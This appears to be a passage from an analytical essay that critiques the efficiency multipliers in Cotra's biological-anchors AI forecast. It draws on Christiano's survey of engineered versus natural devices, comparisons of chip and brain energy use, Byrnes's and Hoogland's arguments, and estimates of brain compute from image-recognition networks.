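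The formula also casts doubt on the albatross's lead. Muscle turns about a fifth of the energy in food into mechanical work, so a bird would need a lift-to-drag ratio of roughly 70 to 150 to reach the albatross's score of 1.4 to 3.0. The usual estimate for an albatross is about 20. Wind probably makes up the difference, because albatrosses soar on differences in wind speed above the waves. The study didn't count the energy they gain this way or lower a flyer's score for time spent gliding. Without wind, the formula gives an albatross about 0.4, which is below the 747's score. Soaring is a real evolved skill, but it draws energy from the wind rather than reducing the energy needed to fly.

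AI Impacts called the study weak evidence about what evolution or engineers could achieve, because it covered few cases and none of the flyers had been optimised for these two measures alone. An albatross also has to feed and breed, and a 747 has to carry passengers quickly. The machines far exceed the animals in speed and cargo. A 747 carries several hundred people at around 900 kilometres an hour.

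The choice of measure can therefore determine the answer. Under Cotra's reasoning, the 747's roughly fourfold shortfall against the albatross would imply a runtime multiplier of 0.4, while the model aeroplane's roughly 10,000-fold shortfall against the butterfly would imply a multiplier of 1,000. The resulting estimates of training compute in the neural network anchors would differ by about six orders of magnitude.

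### How far machines trailed when they first became useful

Engineers will probably build the first transformative model long before the technology matures, so the size of the gap when other inventions first became useful might be a better guide than its size today. AI Impacts' *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions*, the plan for the wider project that includes the flight study, proposes measuring how efficient the first machines to match evolution's performance were compared with evolution's best designs, and how long engineers then took to overtake evolution on efficiency.

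The flight study has enough data for a rough comparison of aircraft with the albatross. AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of Wright Flyer* estimates that the engine of the Wright brothers' first aeroplane used 25 to 55 kilojoules of fuel energy a second, and that the aircraft flew 4.4 metres a second on its better early flights. Adjusted for mass, the central estimate of its distance per unit of energy was about 50 times lower than the albatross's. The Wright Model B, an early production aircraft from 1910, was nearly 30 times less efficient than the albatross, based on the 35-horsepower engine and cruising speed of 40 miles an hour given in AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of Wright model B*. The 747-400, which entered service almost eighty years later, is about 4 times less efficient than the albatross.

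Christiano's survey includes short notes, based partly on informal sources, on the history of three other technologies. The notes compare older devices with modern ones, so combining them with his figures for the gap between modern devices and nature gives an estimate of how far each older device trailed nature.

| Technology and measure | Early example | Gap then (OOM) | Later gap (OOM) |
|---|---|---|---|
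| Aircraft, mass × distance per energy | Wright Flyer, 1903 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Solar panels, payback period | 1960s | 6 | 4 |
| Digital cameras, raw performance | Early 1990s | 4–5 | 3 |
| Digital cameras, manufacturing cost | 1991 | 10 | 6 |
| Processors, FLOP/s per watt | Intel Celeron, 2000 | 4.5 | 1.5 |

Christiano says solar panels became practical in the 1960s, when they cost about 100 times as much as they do now. A one-megapixel digital camera cost $10,000 in 1991, while a phone camera with ten times as many pixels now costs about $15. The Celeron delivered 5e8 FLOP/s on 20 watts, and he thought processors had improved about tenfold every five years since.

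People bought the solar panels, cameras and processors in the table when these were still far less efficient than their biological counterparts, some enormously so. A large gap did not matter much where the organism was not a real competitor. Eyes do not store pictures, and leaves do not supply electricity. The virtual human that Cotra describes, however, would have to do a person's job at about the same cost as the person. Early cameras and solar panels are therefore a poor guide to how much less efficient than the brain the first transformative model could be. They do show that the gap depends strongly on how far a technology has developed.

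Machine learning was fairly young by this standard in 2020, when deep neural networks had been the leading method in image recognition for only about eight years. A forecaster who expects young technologies to trail nature by more than mature ones would choose an efficiency factor larger than the 100 Cotra used. Processors are a reason not to make it too much larger. They improved by three orders of magnitude in less than two decades, and a gap that closes that quickly is weak evidence about a system built ten years later.

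### Whether the cases are a fair sample

Christiano wrote that he would have liked a more representative set of cases, "though it's hard to say what that means". His selection has biases in both directions.

The comparison leaves out some problems because engineers have failed at them, which makes engineers look better than they are. Christiano notes that for many organs, an artificial replacement would be useless if it were a hundred times less efficient, so there is little investment in building one. Biologists do not understand many functions of the liver well enough for engineers to try copying them, and Christiano could not say exactly what an artificial intestine would have to do.

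Christiano's comparisons also leave out problems that engineers solved so thoroughly that nobody thinks to compare the results with biology. The 32 candidate problems in AI Impacts' plan include travelling quickly, picking up heavy things, recording sound and building tall structures. Jets, cranes, microphones and skyscrapers would do well on these, at least in absolute performance. Christiano mostly started from something a body does and looked for a machine that does it equally well, which favours the body. In computing, the same approach would leave out arithmetic, where a cheap calculator outperforms any brain.

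The flight study's sample was also informal. AI Impacts began with the 747 and two animals famous for long-distance flight, the albatross and the butterfly. It then looked for machines with a reputation for fuel efficiency, and included several other planes "for reasons that are now obscure". It could not find data on very small drones, which would have been the natural comparison for a butterfly.

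Research on running robots shows that the result of a comparison can depend on whether it covers whole systems or their parts. *Why can animals outrun robots?* (Burden, 2024) describes a review by Burden and four colleagues in *Science Robotics*, which divided running into five subsystems: power, frame, actuation (muscles and motors), sensing and control. Whole animals clearly outperform robots in range, agility and robustness, and the team expected to find out which subsystem was responsible, but none was. Co-author Tom Libby says in SciTechDaily's *Evolution vs. Engineering* (2024) that the engineered subsystems outperform the biological ones "with only minor exceptions", sometimes by a wide margin. The team concluded that animals are better at combining and controlling their parts.

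This seems to conflict with Christiano's survey, in which light sensors and locomotion are among the areas where engineers do worst compared with nature. The two probably measure different things. Christiano's survey counts the energy each device uses, while roboticists usually care more about measures such as a motor's power-to-weight ratio. Energy matters in the robot study mainly because it limits range. Burden estimates that an animal's metabolism would carry a self-contained runner about ten times as far as petrol would, and nearly a hundred times as far as batteries, but the advantage disappears if the runner can refuel on the way.

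Burden also concludes that engineers' usual ways of scoring parts evidently do not predict how well the whole will perform. His favourite example is a parasitic wasp that destroys more than 7,000 of its roughly 7,400 neurons as it matures, yet can still fly and find hosts to infect with the few hundred that remain. He suspects that a robot with a controller of that size would struggle to balance a pole. If brains owe their advantage to this kind of organisation, comparing chips with neurons or cameras with eyes would miss it entirely. The survey includes no complete system that has to perceive, decide and act, which is the kind Cotra wants to forecast.

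### Why the gap should be similar across fields

Even a fair sample would not be enough without some reason to expect learning systems to follow the pattern. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who has long argued that AI could be catastrophic, thinks there is no such reason. In a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten, he compares computation with electricity. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that human-level AI will arrive when a computer can draw 20 watts, because everyone knows that computers and brains use energy differently. He argues that they also use computation differently, and that people take the comparison of computation more seriously only because they know less about it.

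The survey is a partial answer to this. A dialysis machine has little in common with a kidney, yet it uses at most a few hundred times as much energy, so different mechanisms do not have to use wildly different amounts of energy. But Yudkowsky could reply that the survey only includes pairs that somebody already thought comparable. Alexander's contrary example is the telescope, which forms images in the same way as the eye but differs from it so much that comparing the two is pointless.

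Another objection is that eight pages of rough estimates provide very little support for the claim that, at any given time, human designs trail natural ones by about the same factor in every field. The claim is surprising if you think of each engine or organ as a mechanism with its own physics. It is also unclear which quantities should show the gap. Christiano chose his measures by judgement, and someone else following his description might choose others. For AI, it is not obvious why the gap should apply to model size and not directly to training computation. Cotra applies it to both, with a different factor for each.

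The best reply is a theory of why the gap might be constant. Evolution and engineering both search a huge space of possible designs, and in most fields neither has come close to the best one. The quality of the designs each has found may then depend mainly on how much searching it has done, and only slightly on the field. Evolution has searched for far longer, so if the theory is right, engineers should trail by a similar factor wherever both were improving the same thing and neither was near a physical limit.

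The examples in the survey and the flight study are enough for a first test of this theory. It predicts, among other things, that the gap should shrink where a limit is close. Solar panels seem to fit this prediction. Alexander had written that in a few decades they might be several orders of magnitude better than nature, and a reader of Astral Codex Ten replied that typical panels already capture 15% to 20% of the energy in sunlight, so they can't improve by even one more factor of ten. The narrow range of scores for aircraft also fits.

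The theory also predicts that engineers should catch up at about the same speed in every field, since gaps that were equal across fields in both 1960 and 2020 must have shrunk equally in between. Christiano's figures fit this prediction poorly. Processors gained roughly two orders of magnitude a decade in energy efficiency, while solar panels gained about 0.4 orders of magnitude in price and aircraft less than 0.2 in mass times distance per unit of energy, though aircraft were probably close to a limit. In 2000, processors were still more than four orders of magnitude behind the brain, while airliners had almost caught up with the albatross. If the gaps in Christiano's survey looked similar when he wrote it in about 2018, that was partly a coincidence of timing.

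A defender of Cotra's method can concede that the gap is not constant and still argue that she needed some starting point for how well human designers do compared with evolution. Assuming that they do equally well would also have been a guess, with less evidence behind it. The cases in Christiano's survey centre on a gap of one to three orders of magnitude in evolution's favour, with individual results from about ten times better than nature to several thousand times worse. Cotra's distribution for the runtime multiplier extends three orders of magnitude to either side of its median, which covers nearly all of them. The survey supports that width better than it supports the median of 10.

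## Separating energy, operations, data and architecture

Christiano's survey mostly compares energy, while Cotra's multipliers apply to FLOP. Someone who calls the brain more efficient than a computer could mean any of four things:

- **Hardware.** The brain uses fewer joules per operation. (A joule is the energy a one-watt device uses in a second.)
- **Algorithm.** The brain needs fewer operations to do a job equally well.
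- **Data.** The brain needs less experience to learn the job.
- **Architecture.** The brain arranges its operations, parameters and connections better, for example by storing the strength of each connection at the place where it is needed.

Jacob Cannell's essay on the physical limits of brains and chips, *Brain Efficiency* (2022), draws similar distinctions and adds size and speed. An advantage of one kind does not guarantee the others. For example, a chip that uses half the energy per operation still needs as many operations to run the same program.

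### Energy and training compute as products

Let e be the joules a system uses per FLOP, F its FLOP per subjective second, and S the subjective seconds of experience it needs in training. In Cotra's formula, S is the horizon length times the number of data points. Then:

power at human speed = e × F

training compute = F × S

training energy = e × F × S

Architecture has no symbol because it acts through the other three. A network that performs r FLOP per parameter per subjective second has F/r parameters, so under Cotra's data rule S grows as (F/r)^0.8. Increasing r tenfold while keeping F the same would therefore cut training compute by a factor of 6.3. Architecture also affects e, because chips use energy to move numbers as well as to do arithmetic.

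The table compares GPT-3's training with a human upbringing and shows how far apart the factors can be. It uses Christiano's energy figure for the V100, the kind of chip OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

| Factor | GPT-3 | Human upbringing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joules per FLOP (e) | 6e-12 | 2e-14 | 300 |
| FLOP per subjective second (F) | 3e12 | 1e15 | 0.003 |
| Subjective seconds of experience (S) | 1e11 | 1e9 | 100 |
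| Training FLOP (F × S) | 3e23 | 1e24 | 0.3 |
| Training energy in joules (e × F × S) | 1.8e12 | 2e10 | 90 |

Training GPT-3 took about 90 times as much energy as a human upbringing but only a third as much computation. Neither ratio measures efficiency, because an efficiency comparison needs equal performance and GPT-3 could not do most of what an adult can.

A FLOP-based forecast estimates F × S and then estimates when someone will be able to pay for it. The energy term e affects only the price. Alexander's (2026) retrospective on Cotra's forecast, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, splits the growth of usable computation into spending, FLOP per dollar, the length of training runs and algorithmic progress. Chips that use less energy raise the FLOP per dollar, and better algorithms lower the number of FLOP a developer needs. A forecaster who raises the FLOP requirement because chips waste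 energy therefore counts that waste twice, since it already lowers the FLOP per dollar.

### Byrnes's double-counting objection

In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (2021), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes accuses Cotra of this mistake. His post assumes that human intelligence comes from a learning algorithm very different from deep neural networks, and that researchers will eventually understand and copy that algorithm. He argues that Carlsmith had already accounted for the inefficiency of human technology by translating neurons and synapses into FLOP, the operations that chips perform.

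Byrnes illustrates the point with energy:

1. Simulating a brain takes 1e15 FLOP/s.
2. At 5e9 FLOP per joule, a computer needs 200,000 watts to do this.
3. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so the computer uses 10,000 times as much power, a gap of four orders of magnitude.
4. Someone now points out that human artefacts are typically three orders of magnitude less efficient than biological ones, and adds this to the gap. The total becomes seven orders of magnitude, or 200 megawatts.

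The last step makes no sense, because the 10,000-fold gap is already the human-made artefact's inefficiency. Byrnes thinks Cotra makes a similar mistake when she uses energy comparisons to support a multiplier on FLOP.

Byrnes also questions Cotra's use of one range for running a device and a higher one for manufacturing it. A machine that ran the brain's learning algorithm would learn from about as much experience as a person does. The ratio for S would then be 1, so the ratio for training compute would equal the ratio for F. Cotra's two analogies would therefore imply different values for the same quantity. Byrnes rejects both analogies and expects a factor well below 1, because running an algorithm directly should take less computation than simulating the cells that carry it out.

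### How much of the penalty survives

Cotra has a good reply. Her 2020 report describes the multiplier as an adjustment for "how sophisticated our architectures and algorithms seem to be", and she never meant it to account for electricity use. On this reading, cameras and solar panels are evidence about how well people design things in general, and FLOP are a resource that a learning system can use well or badly. Carlsmith's 1e15 FLOP/s is enough only with the right software, and engineers may have worse software. If machine learning needs 100 times the brain's operations, the total energy gap in Byrnes's example is six orders of magnitude, four from the chips and two from the algorithm.

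Adding the two gaps is therefore valid as long as the second measures only algorithms, but the figures in Christiano's survey cover more than that. A dialysis machine's electricity use depends on both its parts, such as the pump motors, and its overall design. For a computer, the corresponding quantity is e × F, the energy needed to reach a given level of performance. If human devices typically trail biology by two to three orders of magnitude on that measure, and chips account for part of the gap, only the rest can be due to the algorithm.

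Christiano attributed about 1.5 of the 2.5 orders of magnitude between the V100 and the brain to silicon, and the other 1 to structuring the computation differently so that it is easier to program. Subtracting 1.5 from his headline range of two to three orders of magnitude leaves 0.5 to 1.5, which suggests that the algorithm would need roughly 3 to 30 times the brain's operations, with 10 as the middle of the range. After Cotra's tenfold reduction for a job that does not need a whole brain, the runtime multiplier would be 1 instead of 10, and training compute in the neural network anchors would be about 63 times lower.

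Even the order of magnitude for structure is doubtful evidence that more FLOP are needed. Christiano bases it partly on a V100 moving more data per FLOP than simulating a brain would require, and on its using 16-bit numbers where 8 bits would probably do. Both raise the energy used per FLOP without changing how many FLOP the task takes, so they belong mostly in e.

Christiano's survey fits an algorithmic factor of about 10 better than one of 100, but it is weak evidence for either because it contains no algorithms. One could defend Cotra's efficiency factor of 100 by arguing that chips and algorithms are separate artefacts and that each should trail nature by the usual factor. That argument extends the survey's pattern to a kind of design that Christiano never tested.

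### Joules per operation in chips

Christiano's V100 figure is equivalent to 1.7e11 FLOP per joule, 33 times Byrnes's 5e9. Byrnes explained in the comments under his post that his number came from a list of supercomputers, and agreed that AI chips were a better guide.

Much of the difference comes from what the two figures include. Supercomputer rankings use 64-bit arithmetic and count the power used by the whole machine, including its memory and network. Christiano's figure is for 16-bit arithmetic on specialised matrix-multiplication circuits, and counts only the chip's power. At 64-bit precision, a V100 does about 8e12 FLOP/s, or 2.6e10 FLOP per joule, which is only about five times Byrnes's figure.

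A commenter told Byrnes that his estimate was off by three orders of magnitude, because Nvidia's A100 chip performs over 1e15 operations a second on 250 watts. That figure is for 8-bit integers and assumes the chip can skip many multiplications by zero. In ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, the A100 performs about a quarter as many operations a second. The table repeats Byrnes's calculation for several machines, including Nvidia's B200, a newer chip that performs about 2.2e15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision on 1,000 watts.

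| Hardware | Operations per joule | Power for 1e15 per second | Multiple of a 20-watt brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's supercomputer figure | 5e9 | 200 kW | 10,000 |
| Fugaku | 1.5e10 | 67 kW | 3,300 |
| V100, Christiano's figure | 1.7e11 | 6 kW | 300 |
| A100, 16-bit | 1.2e12 | 800 W | 40 |
| A100, 8-bit, skipping zeros | 5e12 | 200 W | 10 |
| B200, 16-bit | 2.2e12 | 450 W | 23 |

The A100 and B200 rows give peak speeds, which real programs rarely reach. Christiano's V100 figure is about half that chip's peak, and halving the B200's speed gives about 900 watts, or 45 times the brain's power. Networking and cooling would add to this. A reasonable estimate for current chips is therefore 10 to 100 times the brain's power, well below Byrnes's factor of 10,000. Cannell gets a similar factor of 30 for 2021 chips by comparing about 300 watts for a chip with about 10 for a brain.

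Byrnes's logic applies whatever the size of the hardware gap. If that gap were 1.5 orders of magnitude, the mistaken total would be 4.5 orders of magnitude instead of 7. But better chips reveal a weakness in estimating the algorithm's share by subtraction. If the total gap stayed at two to three orders of magnitude while chips improved, the algorithm's share would have to grow, even though better chips don't make algorithms worse. The subtraction makes sense only for chips and algorithms from around the time of the survey.

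### Joules per operation in the brain

The brain's energy per FLOP is much less certain than a chip's, because it depends on Carlsmith's estimate. B200s running at full speed would need about 4.5 watts to match the low end of his range, which is less than the brain uses, and about 45 kilowatts to match the high end.

Comparing energy per synaptic event requires fewer assumptions. Dividing 20 watts by Carlsmith's 1e13 to 1e15 synaptic events per second gives 2e-14 to 2e-12 joules per event, if synapses use all the brain's energy. A B200 uses about 4.5e-13 joules per FLOP, which is within that range. Whether the brain has better hardware therefore depends largely on how many FLOP each synaptic event is equivalent to, which Carlsmith puts at 1 to 100. Synaptic operations may also be simpler than a chip's. He cites estimates that a synapse's strength carries between a fraction of a bit and about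 five bits of information, compared with the 16 bits of a half-precision number.

The split between hardware and algorithm thus depends partly on how many FLOP/s a forecaster attributes to the brain. The brain's power use, e × F, is 20 watts whatever the estimate, so a tenfold higher estimate makes its hardware seem ten times more efficient and raises the computation a machine has to match tenfold.

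In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano*, notes from conversations in 2019 and 2020, Christiano proposed guarding against inflated estimates of the brain's FLOP/s by checking that the estimation method gives the right answer for a computer. For a V100, it should give about 1e14 FLOP/s, which is what the chip performs, not the far larger number needed to simulate every transistor. An estimate based on counting synaptic events could be too high for the same reason if synapses are more like transistors than like arithmetic operations.

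The brain's energy use also limits how much computation it can plausibly do. Cells power most of their work with a molecule called ATP, and Carlsmith estimated that the brain uses at most 1e20 ATP molecules a second. Christiano was willing to bet that the brain needs at least ten of them to do the equivalent of one FLOP, which would cap it at 1e19 FLOP/s. This cap is still 10,000 times Carlsmith's central figure, so it excludes only extreme estimates.

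Cannell argues that the brain is within about an order of magnitude of the physical limits on energy efficiency. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes his analysis. This disagreement matters for how cheap computation can eventually become, but not for how many FLOP a transformative model needs.

### The cost of moving data

A FLOP count also leaves out the energy used to move numbers from memory to a chip's arithmetic units. On a large graphics chip, the main memory is about 3 centimetres from those units. Cannell calculates that reading 1e15 bits of connection strengths over that distance takes about 3,000 joules. Running a brain-sized network would require doing this 100 times a second, which would take 300 kilowatts, several hundred times what a B200 would need for the arithmetic. A brain stores each connection strength in the synapse that uses it and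 sends only the neurons' signals over long distances. Cannell says this is about 10,000 times more efficient.

Computers can spread this energy use across many copies of a model running at once, since all the copies can use each strength read from memory. Cannell thinks it would take about 1,000 graphics chips just to hold a brain-sized network, and that these could run about 1,000 copies in parallel. If the copies shared every read, the 300 kilowatts would come to 300 watts per copy. A comment under Cannell's essay puts the total power at about a megawatt, or one kilowatt per copy, which is 100 times the power of a brain but only 10 times that of a human body.

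Chips look much better on other measures of communication. Christiano estimated that a V100 exchanges 1e12 bytes a second with its memory, about ten times the brain's short-distance traffic, and 3e11 with other chips, about 300 times the brain's long-distance traffic. He counted the signals neurons send each other, whereas Cannell counted connection strengths, which a brain never has to move. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* uses a benchmark of how quickly a computer passes information around a network, and puts the brain at 1.8e13 to 6.4e14 TEPS, within an order of magnitude of the supercomputers of its time. According to Byrnes, the fastest machine had reached 1e14 TEPS by 2021.

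Architecture can therefore change energy use by a factor of hundreds without changing the number of FLOP. In a forecast, this affects the price of useful computation, because a developer pays for chips even while they wait for data.

### Hoogland's comparison from sunlight onwards

In *No, human brains are not much more efficient than computers*, Jesse Hoogland (2022) tries to close the energy gap by accounting for where the energy comes from. He counts the whole body's diet as the brain's energy use, which gives about 1e-13 joules per FLOP. The supercomputer Fugaku performs 4.5e17 FLOP/s on 30 megawatts, or 6.7e-11 joules per FLOP. That is about 670 times the brain's figure, though Hoogland puts the ratio at almost 500.

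Hoogland then includes the energy lost between sunlight and the brain or computer. Photosynthesis captures about 1% of the energy in sunlight, and each step up the food chain loses about nine-tenths of what remains. The best solar panels capture over 20%, and transmission loses about a tenth of that. He concludes that people are two to three orders of magnitude worse than machines at obtaining energy from sunlight, which makes brains and computers about equally efficient overall.

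Hoogland's inputs support a smaller correction for people who eat plants. Solar panels and power lines deliver about 18% of the sunlight's energy, which is 18 times what plants capture and 180 times what reaches a meat-eater. After the correction, a plant-eater's brain is still about 37 times more efficient than Fugaku, and a meat-eater's about 4 times. A modern AI chip would have supported his argument better. A B200 at full speed uses only about 4.5 times the body's energy per FLOP, so the same correction makes the chip about 4 times more efficient than a plant-eater and 40 times more efficient than a meat-eater.

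One commenter objected that counting the gut against the brain is no fairer than counting solar panels against a processor. Byrnes replied that the gap hardly matters, because even a computer using 10,000 times a brain's power would cost less in electricity per hour than his local minimum wage. In his own post, he puts the electricity for 200 kilowatts at $20 an hour. At that rate, the 450 watts in the B200 row would cost less than five cents an hour. Energy efficiency is therefore a poor reason to expect AI to arrive late, and even if every step of Hoogland's argument were right, its conclusion would not change either of Cotra's multipliers.

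For training, Hoogland compares GPT-3 with the evolution of social insects and finds evolution 15 to 22 orders of magnitude less efficient. Byrnes suggested comparing GPT-3 with what a person learns in a lifetime instead. Hoogland answered that Cotra's lifetime anchor is still four to five orders of magnitude above GPT-3's training compute. But before Cotra's multiplier is applied, a person's upbringing takes 1e24 FLOP, only about three times as much as training GPT-3. The larger gap depends on the multiplier, so it cannot be evidence for how large the multiplier should be.

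### What the multipliers should cover

| Factor | Runtime multiplier | Lifetime multiplier | Where else it enters the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joules per FLOP | No | No | Price of computation |
| FLOP per subjective second, at equal skill | Yes | Yes | Nowhere |
| Experience needed to learn | No | Yes | Data rule and horizon length, for the neural network and genome anchors |
| FLOP per parameter | No | Only through data | Step from F to the number of parameters |
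| Moving data | No | No | Price of computation |

The runtime multiplier should cover the ratio of operations at equal performance and Cotra's discount for a job that does not need a whole brain. The best evidence for it would be counts of the operations that a brain and a machine use on the same task. The lifetime multiplier should be the ratio of operations times the ratio of experience. GPT-3 read 100 lifetimes' worth of text, so a runtime multiplier of 10 gives a lifetime multiplier of 1,000, which is Cotra's median, and a runtime multiplier of 1 gives 100. Byrnes assumes that machines will learn from as little experience as people, which makes the lifetime multiplier equal to the ratio of operations.

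Three of Cotra's four reasons for a large lifetime multiplier concern experience. They overlap, so a forecaster who added a separate penalty for each would count some data more than once. Her remaining reason, the energy used in manufacturing, concerns neither operations nor experience and should not affect the multiplier.

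## Image recognition networks and the visual cortex

Brains and machines both recognise objects in photographs well, and engineers can count exactly how many operations a machine uses to do it. This makes object recognition the best-known case for the functional method, in which a forecaster finds a brain region whose job a program can already do, counts the FLOP/s the program needs, and divides by the region's share of the brain. For example, if a program running on 1e12 FLOP/s did everything that 1% of the brain does, the whole brain's work would take about 1e14 FLOP/s.

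This functional estimate is of the computation that human-designed programs would need to do a brain's work, so it already includes any inefficiency in those programs. Carlsmith's mechanistic estimate, which is based on counting synapses, is of the computation needed to imitate a brain. Dividing the functional estimate by the mechanistic one gives the efficiency factor that Cotra puts at about 100.

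### Moravec's retina estimate

Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, applied the method to the retina, because biologists understand it unusually well and robot vision programs do similar work. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, each signalling edges or movement in one patch of the image, and the retina processes about ten images a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina would take 1e6 × 10 × 100, or 1e9, instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain would take about 1e14 instructions a second.

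The last step depends on how you measure size. In the mid-1980s Moravec scaled by the number of neurons and got 1e13. He later switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina (Moravec 2004, *Robot Predictions Evolution*). Carlsmith also tries mass, synapses and energy use, and gets whole-brain figures from 1e12 to 1e15.

Which retinal functions are counted matters even more. Besides detecting edges and movement, the retina anticipates motion, adapts to changes in brightness and suppresses vision during rapid eye movements. Two research teams have trained neural networks to predict the spikes of individual retinal cells. By Carlsmith's rough scaling, their networks would need 1e13 to 1e14 FLOP/s for a whole retina, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. The same scaling gives 1e16 to 1e20 FLOP/s for a whole brain.

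Carlsmith doubts that the retina's task requires so much computation. One of the networks would use about 2e10 FLOP/s to predict the signals of 2,500 cells responding to an image of 50 by 50 pixels. An image classifier can label ten much larger pictures a second using half as many FLOP/s. Reproducing a cell's exact signals may be a harder problem than the one the cell helps to solve.

### Carlsmith's visual cortex calculation

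The visual cortex is the part of the brain's outer layer that processes signals from the eyes, and V1 is the first part of it to receive them. Image classifiers are a natural comparison because their internal activity resembles that of the cortex. Some of their units respond to lines at particular angles, as neurons in V1 do. In 2019, Cadena and colleagues used a classifier to predict the spikes of neurons in monkeys' V1 and accounted for about half of the variation that any model could have explained.

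Carlsmith turns the comparison into an estimate for the whole brain in five steps.

1. He chooses EfficientNet-B2, a classifier that Google designed to use little computation. It sorts photographs from ImageNet, a standard test collection, into 1,000 categories. The right category is among its first five guesses about 95% of the time, and a person who took the same test scored 94.9%.
2. The network uses 1e9 FLOP per image.
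3. People can recognise about ten images a second, so the network would need 1e10 FLOP/s to keep up.
4. He puts the visual cortex at 1e9 to 1e10 neurons, or 1% to 10% of the brain's total, and assumes that between 0.3% and 10% of its capacity goes to work like the network's. The low figure corresponds to 1% of V1.
5. He multiplies the network's cost by 10, 100 or 1,000 to correct for what it does worse than people. The factor of 10 allows for the eye's finer resolution, since the optic nerve has about a million fibres and the network takes in only 150,000 numbers. The factor of 100 is roughly the extra cost of BiT-L, a network that copes better with unfamiliar photographs. For 1,000 he adds another factor of ten, which he says he "basically just pulled" out of thin air.

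As a formula:

whole-brain FLOP/s = 1e10 × correction / (share of visual cortex × visual cortex's share of the brain)

| Estimate | Share of visual cortex | Correction | Whole-brain FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 10 | 1e13–1e14 |
| Middle | 1% | 100 | 1e15–1e16 |
| High | 0.3% | 1,000 | 3e16–3e17 |

The full range, 1e13 to 3e17, is almost the same as the mechanistic range of 1e13 to 1e17. Carlsmith takes this as weak evidence that the mechanistic range isn't much too low. The comparison can hardly support a stronger conclusion, because his assumptions move the result by 4.5 orders of magnitude. The share of visual cortex accounts for 1.5 of these, the correction for 2, and the number of neurons in the visual cortex for 1.

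The two methods also count operations differently. EfficientNet-B2's total includes multiplications by zero, while Carlsmith's synapse count counts no operations for a synapse that receives no spike. He cites an estimate by the chip maker Cerebras that ordinary hardware wastes 50% to 98% of a network's multiplications. Leaving these out would lower the functional figures by a factor of 2 to 50.

### How the share changes the multiplier

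Carlsmith changes the share and the correction together, which hides the effect of each. The table below varies them separately and gives the resulting whole-brain FLOP/s, assuming that the visual cortex has 3% of the brain's neurons.

| Share of visual cortex | No correction | Correction of 10 | Correction of 100 | Correction of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 1e14 | 1e15 | 1e16 | 1e17 |
| 1% | 3e13 | 3e14 | 3e15 | 3e16 |
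| 3% | 1e13 | 1e14 | 1e15 | 1e16 |
| 10% | 3e12 | 3e13 | 3e14 | 3e15 |

Raising the share from 0.3% to 10% lowers the estimate by a factor of about 30. Each entry can be converted to a runtime multiplier by dividing it by 1e15, the figure for the brain, and then by 10, because Cotra allows that a transformative model need not match a whole brain. Her median multiplier of 10 appears only in the top right-hand corner, which combines the smallest share with the largest correction. Carlsmith's middle assumptions give 3e15 FLOP/s and a multiplier of 0.3. In the neural network anchors, training would then take about 500 times less compute than under Cotra's median.

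The share of the visual cortex and the size of the correction both depend on how the task is defined, so the most likely combinations probably lie along the table's other diagonal, from top left to bottom right. If the task is to do exactly what EfficientNet-B2 does, mistakes included, no correction is needed and the task uses only a small part of the visual cortex. If the task is to recognise objects as well as a person can, it uses more of the cortex and the network needs a larger correction. This diagonal gives 1e14 to 3e15 FLOP/s and a runtime multiplier between 0.01 and 0.3. Carlsmith's three estimates pair a large share with a small correction and a small share with a large one, which is a sensible way to find outer limits but makes the range about as wide as it can be.

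Estimates from other senses and skills are lower still. Carlsmith cites the engineer Eric Drexler, whose comparisons put the whole brain at about 1e12 FLOP/s based on speech recognition and 1e13 based on translation, and Kurzweil, who gets 1e14 based on locating sounds. Carlsmith did not check these estimates.

Like Christiano's survey, all these cases are biased because they leave out the jobs that engineers have failed to automate, so scaling them up to the whole brain may give too low a figure. Vision is at least a fairer test than arithmetic, because brains evolved to spot food and predators, not to multiply numbers. The visual cortex should therefore be reasonably efficient at recognising objects, whereas multiplying two 32-bit numbers in your head takes an enormous number of spikes and a computer can do it in one FLOP.

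### Scaling up a larger classifier

*Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms*, a LessWrong post prompted by Alexander's essay on Cotra's forecast, makes a simpler calculation. It compares V1 with CoAtNet-7, a much larger classifier that uses 2.6e12 FLOP per image, or 2.6e13 FLOP/s at ten images a second. The brain has about 307 times as many neurons as V1 (86 billion compared with about 280 million), so multiplying by that ratio gives 8e15 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

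This is close to Carlsmith's middle estimate, but only because two large differences nearly cancel. CoAtNet-7 uses 2,600 times as much computation per image as EfficientNet-B2, and the post assumes it does all of V1's work, while Carlsmith's most cautious assumption is 1%. Assuming that CoAtNet-7 does only 1% of V1's work would give 8e17 FLOP/s.

Scaling by neurons rather than volume also raises the estimate. According to the post, V1 has 0.3% of the brain's neurons but 1% of its volume, so scaling by volume would give about 2.6e15. The measures differ largely because the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, which helps control movement, has about 80% of the brain's neurons but 10% of its mass.

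The same comparison gives a rough check on the lifetime multiplier. CoAtNet-7 took 2e23 FLOP to train, and 307 times that is 6e25, or about 60 times the computation of a human upbringing. But this treats the brain as 307 separate classifiers. Under Cotra's rule that larger networks need more data, training one network 307 times the size would take about 30,000 times the computation. That comes to 6e27 FLOP, a lifetime multiplier of 6,000. Her median of 1,000 falls between the two estimates.

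The author had nearly finished before realising how much the visual cortex does besides classifying still images of 512 by 512 pixels:

- It works from a far more detailed image. The eye has 120 million rods (cells that detect dim light), and the network's input has about a quarter of a million pixels.
- It assembles a steady picture from the blurred fragments that the eyes collect as they jump from point to point.
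- It builds something like a three-dimensional model of the scene, though perhaps not in V1.
- It works out what is happening as the scene changes, which includes following movement and keeping track of objects that pass out of sight. Some of this may happen in later visual areas.

The author knew of no algorithm that came close to people at these tasks, and concluded that the original assumption that a program already performed all the functions of a brain region was wrong. Hearing was no better a test, because speech recognition programs still struggled to follow one voice in a noisy room.

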